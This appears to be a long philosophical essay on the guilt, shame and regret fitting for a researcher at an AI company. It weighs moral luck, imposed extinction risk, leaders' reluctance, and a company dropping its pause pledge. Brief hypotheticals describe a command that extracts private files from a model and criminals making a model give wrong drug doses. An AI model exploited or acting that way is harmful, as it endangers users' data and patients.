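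Judith may feel guilty without believing that she did anything wrong. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* discusses a man from an Orthodox Jewish home who has given up its dietary laws but still feels guilty when he orders a Cuban sandwich, which contains pork. On the usual account, which the paper questions, eating pork still strikes him as wrong although he no longer believes it is. If Judith's old colleagues at the nonprofit thought that no decent person would work for an AI company, she may feel guilty in much the same way.

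Shame would fit if the job had made Judith a worse person. Suppose she argued against a hurried release in her first year, and in her third she helps to write an announcement defending one. She has reason to be ashamed if she has become readier to believe whatever suits the company, even if she has not wronged anybody yet, but not if she has learned that the releases are safer than she feared. Reis-Dennis notes that shame also involves a stain, but payment cannot remove it. Judith could give away all her shares and still be someone who had stopped arguing, so she would have to start arguing again to get rid of the shame.

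### What tragic-remorse adds

De Wijze (2005) argued in *Tragic-Remorse* that regret, agent-regret and remorse were all unsuitable for a person with dirty hands. Regret would not do justice to the violation. Agent-regret would not either, because the person did more than cause harm. Remorse would wrongly suggest that the act was unjustified.

In his later paper, de Wijze describes tragic-remorse as a special way of feeling guilt and shame. People who feel it do not think they are morally defective, as ordinary wrongdoers should. They feel dirtied because other people's evil forced them to choose between terrible options. One of his examples, based on a real case in Frankfurt, is a police chief who threatens to torture a kidnapper to save a child. He contrasts this with a parent who breaks a promise of a trip to the park because someone is very ill. The parent can make up for it with another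 walk and an ice cream, but de Wijze thinks nothing can make up for the threat of torture.

It is unclear what the feeling of being dirty adds. If the police chief feels guilty towards the kidnapper but still believes that he chose rightly, he already recognises both the wrong and the justification. Nick (2019) defends tragic-remorse on the grounds that it helps people understand what morality requires, makes them deliberate properly and makes their behaviour intelligible to others. These are good reasons to want politicians to feel it, but a useful feeling can still be inaccurate. The most defensible version of tragic-remorse is guilt towards a particular victim, felt by someone who stands by the decision, whether or not they also feel dirty.

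### Four versions of Judith's job

Suppose Judith discovers that anyone can get customers' private files out of one of the company's models by typing a certain command. The engineers need six weeks to fix the flaw. Judith's confidentiality agreement forbids her to tell outsiders, and any warning would help thieves find the flaw. Rosa, who manages a clinic, asks her whether it is safe to load patients' records into the model. Judith says she cannot give advice, and Rosa loads the records. In the fifth week, thieves find the flaw for themselves and copy them.

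If Judith was right to keep quiet because a leak would have exposed thousands of other people sooner, tragic-remorse fits. Rosa trusted her, and Judith knowingly let her walk into danger. The threat from thieves forced this choice on Judith, which also suits de Wijze's account. Once the flaw is fixed, Judith should want to tell Rosa what she knew. But if Judith kept quiet only because she had signed an agreement and did not want to lose her shares, her silence was not justified, and ordinary guilt and remorse would fit instead.

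Now suppose Judith publishes a method for catching deceptive models, so that every company can use it. To her surprise, a rival adapts it to make its own models more reliable and brings out the next one four months early. Mild agent-regret fits, because her paper helped speed up the race. She did not deceive anyone or let down anyone who relied on her, and the rival made its own decision. Guilt would fit if a colleague had warned her that this would happen and she had not bothered to read the warning.

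In a third version, Judith helps train a model that criminals later use to shut down a hospital's computers, and two patients die. If she did her work carefully and had no particular reason to expect the attack, agent-regret fits again. It should be much stronger, because people have died and she helped make the tool the criminals used. The criminals are to blame for the deaths, but it would be strange if Judith felt no differently from someone who had only read about the attack. If she had skipped a test that would have revealed the danger, she should feel guilty as well.

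In the last version, Judith does no research. The company pays her as an adviser and puts her photograph on its website, but never asks for her advice. Shame fits, because she is letting the company use a reputation for independence that she no longer deserves. Lending her name might still be right on balance, if it persuades the board to pay for a larger safety team. She could be glad about the larger team and still be ashamed of letting the company use her reputation.

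If two young researchers join because they assume she has checked the company's safety work, she has also misled them. Guilt towards them would then be fitting, and she could act on it by telling them she never checked. But if she had examined the company's work and honestly thought it was careful, she would have no reason to be ashamed of saying so publicly.

### How much guilt, and for how long?

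Judith's guilt about Rosa should be in proportion to what she did to Rosa. Protecting the other customers gives Judith a reason to stand by her decision, but it does not make Rosa's loss any smaller. Judith should still feel less guilty than the thieves, who had no justification for stealing the records.

When someone is at fault, the amount of guilt that fits may also depend on luck, as it did for Wolf's two negligent drivers. Reis-Dennis gives the example of Macbeth, who sends murderers to kill Banquo and his son Fleance. Fleance escapes, so only Banquo comes back to haunt Macbeth. Macbeth is equally to blame for ordering both killings, but Reis-Dennis thinks he owes a larger debt for the one that succeeded.

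Philosophers disagree about whether people can stop being blameworthy for what they have done. Clarke, in *Still Guilty*, argues that people who are blameworthy for something remain blameworthy for it forever. Convicts who have served their sentences may owe society nothing more, but they are still guilty of their crimes. Andreas Carlsson thinks that being blameworthy means deserving to feel guilty, so people can stop being blameworthy once they have felt guilty enough.

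Clarke objects that, if death is the end, the dead cannot deserve to feel anything, so Carlsson's view implies that we cannot appropriately blame even the worst tyrants of the past. He also thinks that wrongdoers do not become less blameworthy by suffering, just as Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, did not become less praiseworthy by enjoying people's praise.

But Clarke agrees that the feeling can reasonably fade. In his example, ten-year-old Megan accidentally lets her ball roll into Mr Anderson's flowerbed, and he screams at her. Thirty years later, it would be unreasonable for Megan to resent him as much as she did that day. Anderson can reasonably feel less guilty too, although Clarke thinks he is just as blameworthy as before. Fritz (2025), in *A Permissive View of Fitting Emotional Change*, argues that an emotion can still fit when it fades and when it returns, even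 though its object has not changed. Judith might seldom think about Rosa for two years and then feel terrible when she meets one of the patients. She would not have been wrong to feel less in the meantime.

Clarke writes about people who are to blame for what they did, and Judith may not be to blame for a justified silence. But time does not change the fact that she failed Rosa. She has good reason to feel less guilty once she tells Rosa the truth and helps her protect the patients.

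### Could a good person feel nothing?

Most philosophers who write about dirty hands expect good politicians to suffer. In *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, Tillyris (2019) calls this the "no pain, no gain hypothesis" and rejects it, arguing that politicians who suffer over every compromise may eventually stop noticing what they are doing, or leave politics. Tillyris mentions Tim Farron, who resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017, saying he was torn between the job and living as a faithful Christian.

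Tillyris prefers Hoederer, the Communist leader in Sartre's play, who openly admits that he has dirty hands and shows no anguish about it. Hoederer has what the philosopher Stuart Hampshire called "guilty knowledge". He expects to face bad choices in politics, and he knows the harm they involve. Tillyris argues that a person can know this without feeling guilty.

Tillyris also questions whether inner conflict has to be painful. Some people may find it painful only because they believe it means something is wrong with them, and then take the pain as proof. Tillyris traces this belief to Plato, who thought a healthy soul was harmonious. Hampshire preferred a view he found in Heraclitus, that conflict is a normal part of life and even a source of energy.

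Tillyris's main historical example is Winston Churchill, who wrote of "the inward excitement which comes from a prolonged balancing of terrible things". Tillyris argues that Churchill understood the moral cost of bombing German cities but did not anguish over it. However, Tillyris also cites, in a footnote, Alex Bellamy's finding that nothing indicates Churchill had moral concerns about the bombing when it began. If Bellamy is right, Churchill may have been calm because he had not noticed the cost, so the example does not show that someone can fully understand the cost and remain calm.

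Still, Tillyris is right that a person can acknowledge a wrong without suffering much. The dissertation *How Should One Feel?* challenges the common argument that painful feelings show others we still care about the value we acted against. Judith can show that she cares by telling Rosa the truth and helping her. Her sleepless nights don't help Rosa, except perhaps by reassuring her that Judith takes what happened seriously.

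If Judith was right to keep quiet, she is not to blame for that choice, and it is hard to see why she would deserve to suffer for it. This is so even if, as some philosophers think, wrongdoers deserve to suffer from guilt and their pain has value even when it helps nobody. A good person in her position could understand exactly what she had done to Rosa, do her best to put it right, and feel only a little guilt. But if she met Rosa and felt nothing, we would reasonably wonder whether she had understood.

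### Moral distress and moral injury

Clinicians study some of these feelings as harms to the people who have them. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984 for what nurses feel when they know the right thing to do but their institutions make it almost impossible. Judith might feel moral distress if she thought a model was unsafe and couldn't delay its release. Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. Much of the research on it concerns soldiers.

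Some philosophers apply both ideas to people with dirty hands. Daniel Tigard argues that such people may feel guilt, anger and anxiety, and constantly wonder whether those feelings are appropriate. Joe Wiinikka-Lydon thinks they can suffer a moral injury, after which they no longer feel able to live up to their idea of a good person.

Suffering of this kind does not show that a person did wrong, and depression may lead people to judge their past too harshly. One soldier may become ill with guilt over a killing that wronged nobody, while another may not suffer at all after a murder. If Judith became ill because of what happened to Rosa, she should get treatment whether or not her guilt was fitting. A good therapist could help her recover without telling her that Rosa had no grounds for complaint.

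## Imposing a catastrophic risk that never materializes

Judith's silence had a victim, because thieves copied the records of Rosa's patients. The danger that brought Judith to the company may never harm anyone. She puts the chance of a catastrophe within a decade at about one in ten, so she expects that she and the schoolteacher in Leeds will both be alive in 2046. Suppose she is right and AI has turned out well. Judith will have helped to speed up a technology that she thought might kill the teacher, but the teacher will have lived to retire. What would Judith have to regret?

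### Judging a gamble by how it turns out

In *Moral Luck* (1979), a companion piece to Williams's paper of the same name, Nagel pointed out that we often judge people for things that depend partly on luck. Only one of Wolf's two negligent drivers hit a child, and we tend to blame that driver more, although neither controlled whether a child ran out. Yet most of us also believe that people don't deserve blame for what they could not control. Nagel found both beliefs natural and did not claim to know how to reconcile them.

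Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck, and Judith has had all of them. Her temperament is partly luck, since she did not choose to be conscientious. Luck also helps determine which situations test people. He observes that someone who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. If Judith had finished her doctorate in 1996, nobody would have offered her a job that might help to end the world. Luck also affects the earlier events that shape people's decisions, and the results of their actions.

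Luck in how things turn out matters most here. In one of Nagel's examples, someone carelessly leaves a baby in the bath with the water running. While running back upstairs, this person already knows that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned, and have merely been careless if not. The verdict depends on the outcome, but anyone can work out both possible verdicts before learning what happened.

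The result of a deliberate gamble may even determine whether people are praised or blamed for taking it. The Decembrists persuaded Russian troops to revolt against the tsar in 1825. Nagel thinks they would be heroes if they had won, but because they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments the troops received. He also thinks some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right", though he doesn't explain how to recognise them. If building a technology that might kill everyone is one of them, Judith's company is doing wrong even if nobody ever dies.

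Williams's main example was a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will be any good. Lang (2018) explains in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that Williams thought only success could give Gauguin a basis for thinking his choice was justified. If his ship sinks on the way, he will lack that basis, but he will not have been wrong about himself. If he arrives, paints for years and turns out to have no talent, he will have been wrong about himself. Even if he succeeds, his family can still complain that he left them.

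Lang asks what use the justification is to Gauguin if it gives him no answer to his family. After trying six readings of Williams, Lang settles on the idea that success changes how Gauguin sees his life. His paintings now give his life much of its meaning, so he can no longer regret the whole decision, though he may still be sorry for what his family suffered because of it. Lang is not satisfied with this either. A painter who failed might also come to feel that the journey had been worthwhile, and some changes of outlook are changes for the worse. Similarly, by 2046 Judith may be glad she took the job simply because she has spent twenty years in it.

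It is also unclear what would count as success for her. Gauguin made his good paintings himself, but humanity could survive for reasons unrelated to Judith's work. AI might never have been as dangerous as she feared, or someone at another company might have found a way to control it. If her tests caught a model that would have killed people, she would have succeeded much as Gauguin did. If the company went bankrupt before using them, she would be like Gauguin in the shipwreck. If the tests never worked, she would be like the painter without talent, even if the world was doing well.

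Walzer discusses a bolder view in a footnote. He finds it in *Humanism and Terror*, by the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and calls it "a kind of delayed utilitarianism". On this view, a politician who does something terrible for a good cause feels guilty because he may have done it for nothing. If the good result comes, he is justified and can stop feeling guilty. Otherwise he has committed a crime.

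Walzer replies that the politician will be relieved if things go well, but that relief does not justify him. His victims might absolve him when they see the happy result, but "history has no powers of absolution". Walzer adds that actual results have many causes, which may come together by chance. He thinks that Merleau-Ponty turns politics into gambling, and that a gambler's anxiety does little to prevent terrible crimes.

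This is a good reply in Walzer's torture case, because the prisoner suffers whether or not anyone finds the bombs. It is less obviously good as a reply to Judith, who may never hurt the teacher. She has something to answer for in 2046 only if exposing someone to a risk can be wrong in itself.

### Can a risk wrong someone it never hurts?

In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her housemate while the housemate sleeps. The gun does not fire, and the woman never does it again. Even if the housemate never finds out, and so is never frightened, most people would say that she has a serious complaint, but philosophers disagree about what it is.

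Claire Finkelstein thinks the risk itself harms the housemate, because people want not to be at risk and the risk frustrates that desire. Bowen objects that we normally want to avoid risks only because we want to avoid injuries. He gives the example of Dan, who wants it to snow so that he can go skiing. If it snows but Dan never goes, getting his wish has done him no good. Likewise, failing to avoid a risk does a person no harm if no injury follows.

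In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues instead that risks can reduce people's autonomy. As Bowen explains it, someone who lays a trap on your path takes away your option of stepping there safely, even if you never wanted to. With enough traps, you could not go anywhere. According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, Oberdiek's later version rests on people's interest in having enough safe options to plan a life.

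Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from somebody who lives and works in a city. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, objects that some risks remove no options and only make a bad result more likely. Bowen adds that the sleeping housemate was not choosing anything, and that playing roulette with a baby would be just as bad, though a baby has no autonomy to lose. The comparison with traps also fits the risk from AI poorly, because that risk doesn't make one path less safe than another. The teacher would be in the same danger anywhere on Earth.

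Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that imposing a risk on someone is wrong because it fails to respect them. A gunman who shoots at a woman in a coma and misses has not reduced her options, but he has treated her as a target. Placani thinks this damages her interest in dignity, so it harms her as well as wronging her. Placani's account is the most convincing explanation of the roulette case, since the woman with the gun treated her housemate's life as a plaything.

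But Placani argues mainly about people who impose a risk because they want to cause harm, and allows only that reckless or negligent people may also damage someone's dignity. Judith does not want to harm anybody. To show that she lacked respect for the teacher, a critic would have to show that she took the teacher's safety too lightly. That is hard to show about Judith, who took the job only after estimating that it would make everybody safer, and easier to show about Tom, who has hardly thought about the danger.

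### Toast and revolvers

If every risk wronged the people exposed to it, a careful driver would wrong every pedestrian she passed. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm considers two ways to defend a right against risk without ruling out ordinary life. One is to say that only risks above some threshold violate the right. The other is to say that even tiny risks infringe it, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement, and the person who imposed the risk then owes compensation.

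Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, finds problems with a right against risk imposition both with and without a probability threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. A man puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random, and fires it at his sleeping neighbour. The chance of killing him is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but the neighbour surely has a complaint. Without a threshold, the man also infringes his neighbour's rights by making toast, since toasters sometimes start fires, and it would be strange if his wish for toast were enough to outweigh a right.

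Smith's solution is to ask whether the harm would need a special explanation. If the man shot his neighbour dead, the death would need none, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and could as easily have been in that one as in any other. If he killed his neighbour by making toast, we would look for a cause such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith proposes that we have a right against risks of the first sort, however improbable the harm. The proposal would probably also clear the careful driver, since she would normally hit someone only if something unusual went wrong.

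People who disagree about AI will apply this test differently. If, as Bengio charged, the companies have no convincing technical solution, a disaster would hardly need a special explanation, and the companies would be infringing everybody's rights even if a disaster was unlikely. Someone who expects ordinary engineering to keep AI under control will see a disaster as more like a toaster fire. Judith can add that her contribution to the company's speed would cause a disaster only if many other people also made mistakes. Smith suggests we are less responsible for harm that depends on outside factors of this kind.

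### Eight thousand expected deaths

Suppose Judith recalculates her effect after a year and gets smaller numbers, which are as invented as the earlier ones. She adds 0.0001 percentage points to the chance of extinction by helping the company move faster, and removes 0.0003 percentage points by catching deceptive models. The world has 8 billion people.

| | Change in each person's chance of being killed | Change in expected deaths |
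|---|---|---|
| Added speed | Up by 1 in a million | 8,000 more |
| Safety work | Down by 3 in a million | 24,000 fewer |
| Both together | Down by 2 in a million | 16,000 fewer |

As before, the expected deaths are not a particular group of people whom Judith will kill, because extinction will either kill all 8 billion people or not happen at all.

Smith describes a family of theories on which people should act so that the strongest complaint anyone has against them is as weak as possible. On the "ex ante" version, we judge complaints before we know what will happen, and discount them by how unlikely the harm is. The teacher's chance of dying falls by two in a million, so on balance the teacher has no complaint, and neither does anybody else.

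In *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), Holm defends the "ex post" view that we should judge complaints by how things turn out for each person. A vaccine might, for example, save three people in every million and kill one. It makes everybody safer, but some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and on the ex post view their complaints may count in full. Holm admits that this view seems to prohibit many activities that most of us accept.

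Extinction differs from the vaccine case because nobody loses while somebody else gains. The people Judith endangers are the same people she is trying to protect, since her added speed could cause a disaster that kills everyone and her safety work could prevent one. This is also the main difference from the torture case. The prisoner can say that the politician made him suffer for other people's benefit, but Judith added to the teacher's danger in the course of reducing it. She is more like a surgeon whose operation has one chance in a million of killing a patient and three chances in a million of saving her.

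But Judith can subtract the danger she adds from the protection she provides only where she could not have provided the protection without adding the danger. Suppose she spent six weeks helping the sales team make a model more attractive to banks. That work accounts for a quarter of the added risk, or 2,000 expected deaths. It made nobody safer and she could have refused to do it, so the teacher does have a complaint about it. Judith cannot excuse it by pointing to the 24,000 deaths she prevents with her other work, just as a surgeon cannot excuse driving home drunk on Friday by pointing to the lives she saved that week.

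The result would again reverse if Judith's effect on speed were more than three times her estimate. A second Jotwell review, of Oberdiek's book on risk, points out that the size of a risk depends greatly on how we describe it. Oberdiek answers that we have a duty to describe the risks we impose in a way we could justify to other people. If Judith's job included six weeks in sales, she could not justify to the teacher describing it as "running safety tests".

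### What if nobody agreed to it?

A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking her wrongs her, even if the operation improves her chances. Nobody asked the teacher either. Placani uses "consent" to include whatever a reasonable person would accept, and Judith might say a reasonable person would accept a lower chance of dying. Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients, who cannot answer. Judith cannot ask 8 billion people, but governments could ask on behalf of many of them.

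However, the teacher would most want to refuse the company's whole project, not Judith's attempt to make it safer. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) describe Chandler, Arizona, where Google was testing self-driving cars in 2018. Some residents threw rocks at the cars, slashed their tyres and even waved guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a man's ten-year-old son. Even if the trials eventually made the streets safer, the residents could still object that a company had experimented on their streets without their agreement. They would have a weaker objection to an engineer who had joined only to improve the brakes.

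The company's total risk can also be far above the threshold when each employee's share is below it. Suppose it has 3,000 employees who each add one chance in a million, as Judith does, against a threshold of one in 500,000. Leaving aside any protection they provide, together they add 0.3 percentage points, or 24 million expected deaths, which is 1,500 times the threshold. As with the hospital deaths, dividing the total among the staff would excuse a large company too easily. We therefore have to judge the joint risk too, and the teacher has a strong complaint about it.

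The teacher should direct most of that complaint at Helen if Judith's work, with all its side effects counted, makes people safer. Smith discusses a man who dumps a toxic chemical in a river with a million people living downstream. Each of them has a one in a million chance of harm, so if the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that he harms at least one person. Suppose instead that a factory dumps the chemical, and one of its employees fits a filter that halves each person's risk. The chance that anybody is harmed drops to about 39%. The people downstream should be glad of her work, unless the filter is the reason the factory got its licence. Likewise, if Judith's presence reassures regulators or attracts talented recruits, she has to count the effect of that among the harms she does.

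Some people may also lose out despite Judith's average. The added speed probably matters soon, while the protection may matter later. Suppose the extra one-in-a-million risk falls entirely within the next five years and the protection all comes afterwards. A man of ninety-six who will almost certainly die within five years then bears the risk while younger people get the protection, so Judith cannot tell him that she has made him safer. He is in something like the prisoner's position, although he has far less to complain about, since he faces only a tiny chance of losing a few years.

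The money is also distributed unequally, and the teacher gets none of the $700,000. That does not give the teacher a reason to object to work that makes everyone safer, because Judith's pay does not make the teacher worse off. But the unequal distribution does matter for the six weeks in sales, when the shareholders, including Judith, took the profit and everybody else shared the risk.

### Nobody left to be sorry

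The lorry driver can regret the child's death because he outlived the child, and he can tell the parents that he regrets it. If AI kills everyone, Judith will be dead too, and nobody will be left to apologise or to be compensated. If AI does not kill everyone, there will be no extinction for her to regret. So she could never feel agent-regret about human extinction, though she could feel it about a near miss or a lesser catastrophe that left survivors.

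The verdict of history is even less useful here than Walzer thought, because there will be historians in 2046 only if humanity survives. In the same way, someone who interviewed former players of Russian roulette would meet only survivors. Humanity's survival would not show whether the companies had been careful or everyone had been lucky.

Extinction would also make it impossible to compensate anyone afterwards. The hiker in the blizzard was allowed to burn the furniture because he could pay for it later. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that the risks we may impose depend partly on whether we could repair the harm. A very strict rule of this kind would forbid driving, since nobody can repair a death. But a driver's insurer can at least support the family, whereas a company that caused extinction could do nothing for anyone. This counts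 heavily against Helen's decision to run the risk, and in favour of work that reduces it.

Judith therefore has to reckon with the catastrophe before it happens, or with having imposed the risk, and she can do both. Like the person running up to the bathroom in Nagel's example, she can already work out what she will have done if the worst happens. If her six weeks in sales made the difference, she would have helped to kill everyone for the sake of a better product. Unlike the person on the stairs, who can only run faster, she can refuse the next sales project.

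If she reaches 2046 and everyone is well, she will have no deaths to regret. She may still have reason to feel guilty about the six weeks, because she knowingly endangered other people for no good reason, and their good luck does not change that. She will have much less reason to feel guilty about the rest of her work if it made them safer.

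## Reluctance as a test of who can be trusted with dangerous power

Judith can refuse the next sales project, but the schoolteacher in Leeds cannot make her do so and can only hope that the people building AI are the sort who would refuse. In *Politics and Moral Character*, Williams asked what sort of people we should want in posts that sometimes require disagreeable acts. His answer, the reluctance criterion, is that only people who are reluctant to do something disagreeable when it really is necessary "have much chance of not doing it when it is not necessary".

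Williams used "reluctance" to mean genuine disquiet about the answer, not just slowness in reaching it. The minister who lied to pass her clean-water bill meets his standard if she still dislikes the lie after deciding to tell it. He did not want her to make a show of her disquiet. "Sackcloth is not suitable dress for politicians," he wrote, and he saw no point in having leaders who are unhappy but just as ruthless as everyone else.

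### Why want reluctant people?

Williams's main reason is that nobody has a disposition simply to get every decision right. People judge how much an objection matters partly by habits of feeling, and Williams called a habit of reluctance "an essential obstacle against the happy acceptance of the intolerable". In a group, people also depend on what their colleagues are willing to say and hear. Williams had known a politician who used to dismiss moral objections as "not a serious political argument". If Helen's managers talk like that, staff will stop mentioning that a release might hurt people, even when that risk ought to decide the matter.

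He thought disagreeable acts were most insidious when they served no clear and noble purpose but seemed necessary just to keep going, or to keep a worthy project from becoming impossible later. Helen might hurry a release to please investors, so that the company can still afford its safety team next year. Such reasons are hard to prove wrong, and someone who does not mind acting on them may accept one after another.

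His other reason is that reluctance is the correct reaction even when the act is necessary, because the act still wrongs someone. The minister's colleague can justly complain that she lied to him, and she is uneasy because she recognizes this.

A utilitarian can accept the argument about habits, as Hare did when he defended useful guilt. But Williams thought utilitarians could make no sense of a moral cost, as distinct from lost welfare and other harms they have already counted in reaching the decision. For a utilitarian, the minister's disquiet about a justified act is mistaken, though the tendency to feel it may be worth having because it also produces disquiet about unjustified acts. Williams thinks the disquiet is correct in both cases.

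The public could use reluctance to choose leaders even if the utilitarian is right, since the public needs only a reliable warning. But Walzer's objection to Hare applies here too, since a leader who thinks the warning is usually false may stop feeling reluctant. The second reason therefore matters mostly to reluctant people themselves, because it explains why they should not try to get over their reluctance.

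The first reason is a claim about how people behave, and Williams offered no evidence for it beyond his sense of how judgment works. We do not choose surgeons for their dislike of cutting people open, and review by colleagues probably prevents more unnecessary operations than that dislike does. Williams could reply that a patient who has consented has no complaint, so there is no wrong for the surgeon to notice. Even so, the example suggests that outside checks can prevent some of the unnecessary wrongs he wanted reluctance to prevent.

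### Do people trust the reluctant?

Psychologists have tested the related question of whom people trust. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless Adam pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. In one experiment, 144 Americans played a game for real money with a partner who had said either that Adam should push the man or that he should not. They could send the partner some of their money, which the experimenters multiplied, and the partner then decided how much to send back. Participants sent 59% of their money to partners who had opposed pushing the man and 40% to partners who had endorsed it.

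Another of their experiments, with 292 participants, comes closer to Williams's claim because participants also learned whether the partner had found the decision very easy or very difficult. They rated the moral character of someone who would push the man about half a standard deviation higher if that person had found the decision difficult. Difficulty also narrowed the gap between people who would push and people who refused when participants ranked possible partners. But it did not significantly raise ratings of the person's trustworthiness or the amount of money participants sent. Participants trusted people who refused to sacrifice the man, whereas Williams recommended people who would do such a thing reluctantly when they had to.

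The result also depended on the kind of harm. Some of the 740 participants in one version read about a trolley that Adam could divert onto a side track, where it would kill one worker. They trusted partners about equally whichever answer the partners had given. The worker's death is a side effect, like the danger Judith adds, so these experiments give little reason to expect the public to distrust her for accepting it.

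FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication, from 2017, in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. But a later and larger study, *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), found a more complicated pattern. It analysed 930 people who each played eight trust games with partners who had supposedly answered versions of a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital, where venting the gas would save several patients and harm a soldier. Participants mainly trusted partners who had answered as they would have. Since most participants favoured venting the gas, partners who favoured it got more trust on average. Everett and colleagues had looked for this pattern without finding it consistently, but it appeared in later work by the same group. If Bostyn and colleagues are right, a leader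 who agonises in public may mainly win over people who already share his view.

In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) studied the speed of decisions instead of their stated difficulty. They told 119 people about two men who each found a wallet full of cash, one of whom decided quickly and the other only after long deliberation. Participants thought worse of the quick man if both kept the money and better of him if both handed it in. In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a poor mother whose rich employer offers to triple her salary if he can adopt her son, although she suspects his motives. Students judged her more harshly if she accepted in three seconds than if she took three days. If she refused, a quick answer helped her slightly, but not to a statistically significant degree. Students took a quick decision as a sign that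 she was certain, and her certainty as a sign that she had only one strong motive.

Pamela's decision to sell her son was plainly wrong, so it is a poor match for a justified act. A closer match is a hospital director's decision to let a sick child die to buy equipment for other patients. An earlier study found that people condemned such a director more if he deliberated for a long time. Critcher and colleagues repeated the study with 181 students and found the opposite. On a nine-point scale of how severely to treat him, the quick director scored 4.15 and the slow one 3.39. A second repeat, in which students compared two directors, had a result in the same direction.

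Hesitation can count for or against someone. People may conclude that Helen cares about the danger if she agonises before releasing a risky model, but that she cares about the money if she agonises before cancelling one.

These experiments all measured what people think of others. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, also measured how the people being judged behaved. Their dilemma was the footbridge case with a trapdoor instead of a push. Participants again placed more trust in people who rejected the sacrifice, but the 38 people who rejected it returned 33% of the money and the 34 who endorsed it returned 34%. In a second study, participants expected people who rejected the sacrifice to be more generous to strangers, but they were not. The samples were small and the stakes were a few cents, but the results are a reason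 to be cautious about judging character by stated scruples.

None of this tests Williams's own claim. To test it directly, researchers would give people a good reason to do something disagreeable, record how much they disliked doing it, and later give the same people a bad reason. If Williams is right, the people who disliked it most should be the most likely to refuse when the reason is bad.

### When reluctance fails

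Suppose Helen tells an interviewer that she loses a night's sleep over every release. She may be lying, and Walzer had a similar suspicion about Weber's suffering servant. Suppose half of all chief executives are truly reluctant and say so, but four in five of the rest also say they are. Hearing Helen say it then raises the chance that she is truly reluctant from 50% to only 56%. Now suppose that six in ten reluctant executives would cancel a profitable release at some point, but only one in ten of the others would. Seeing her cancel one would raise the chance from 50% to 86%. The figures are invented, but they show why an action that few people would take unless they were reluctant is better evidence than talk.

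Helen may also be sincere and release every model anyway. Perhaps every release was necessary. But if she has reluctantly approved twenty models and never stopped one, her reluctance may not be preventing unnecessary releases, which is what Williams wanted it to do. It might even make the next release easier, if she comes to feel that a sleepless night makes up for a risky decision.

Too much reluctance is also dangerous. Suppose criminals find a way to make the company's model recommend wrong drug doses, and two hundred hospitals rely on it. Switching it off will harm some patients, and leaving it on will probably harm more. Helen hates to hurt anyone, so she spends two days looking for a third option while patients receive the wrong doses. Williams saw this problem and thought decent politics lay somewhere between cynicism and an "absurd failure" to accept that some moral considerations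 must give way. Helen's dislike of causing harm should make her ask for a better reason before acting, but she should act once she has one.

Williams thought that testing leaders by whether they would commit violence with their own hands could backfire, since people prepared to do it themselves might be "far too willing to order it". A better test is whether leaders accept losses to avoid harm. For example, a company could promise to stop in certain circumstances and make the promise hard to withdraw. It could also stop when stopping loses money, or give outsiders the power to stop it. Each of these can have a less flattering explanation. A company may make a promise it never expects to have to keep, stop because it fears a lawsuit, or welcome outside rules because they hurt its rivals more.

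### A dropped pledge, a pause and a proposal

Companies do not have feelings, but Williams's first reason applies to groups as well as individuals. A company's rules affect which objections its staff can raise and what happens when they do. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. On 24 February 2026 the company published a new version without that pledge.

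Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. The American government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It promised instead to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of non-binding safety goals.

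According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes help him only because he cannot undo them when he most wants to, whereas Anthropic could always loosen its own restrictions. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that a footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without similar ones. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause.

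Sophie Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than maintain a promise it will not follow, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But they also think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing similar reports. Other readers were harsher. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

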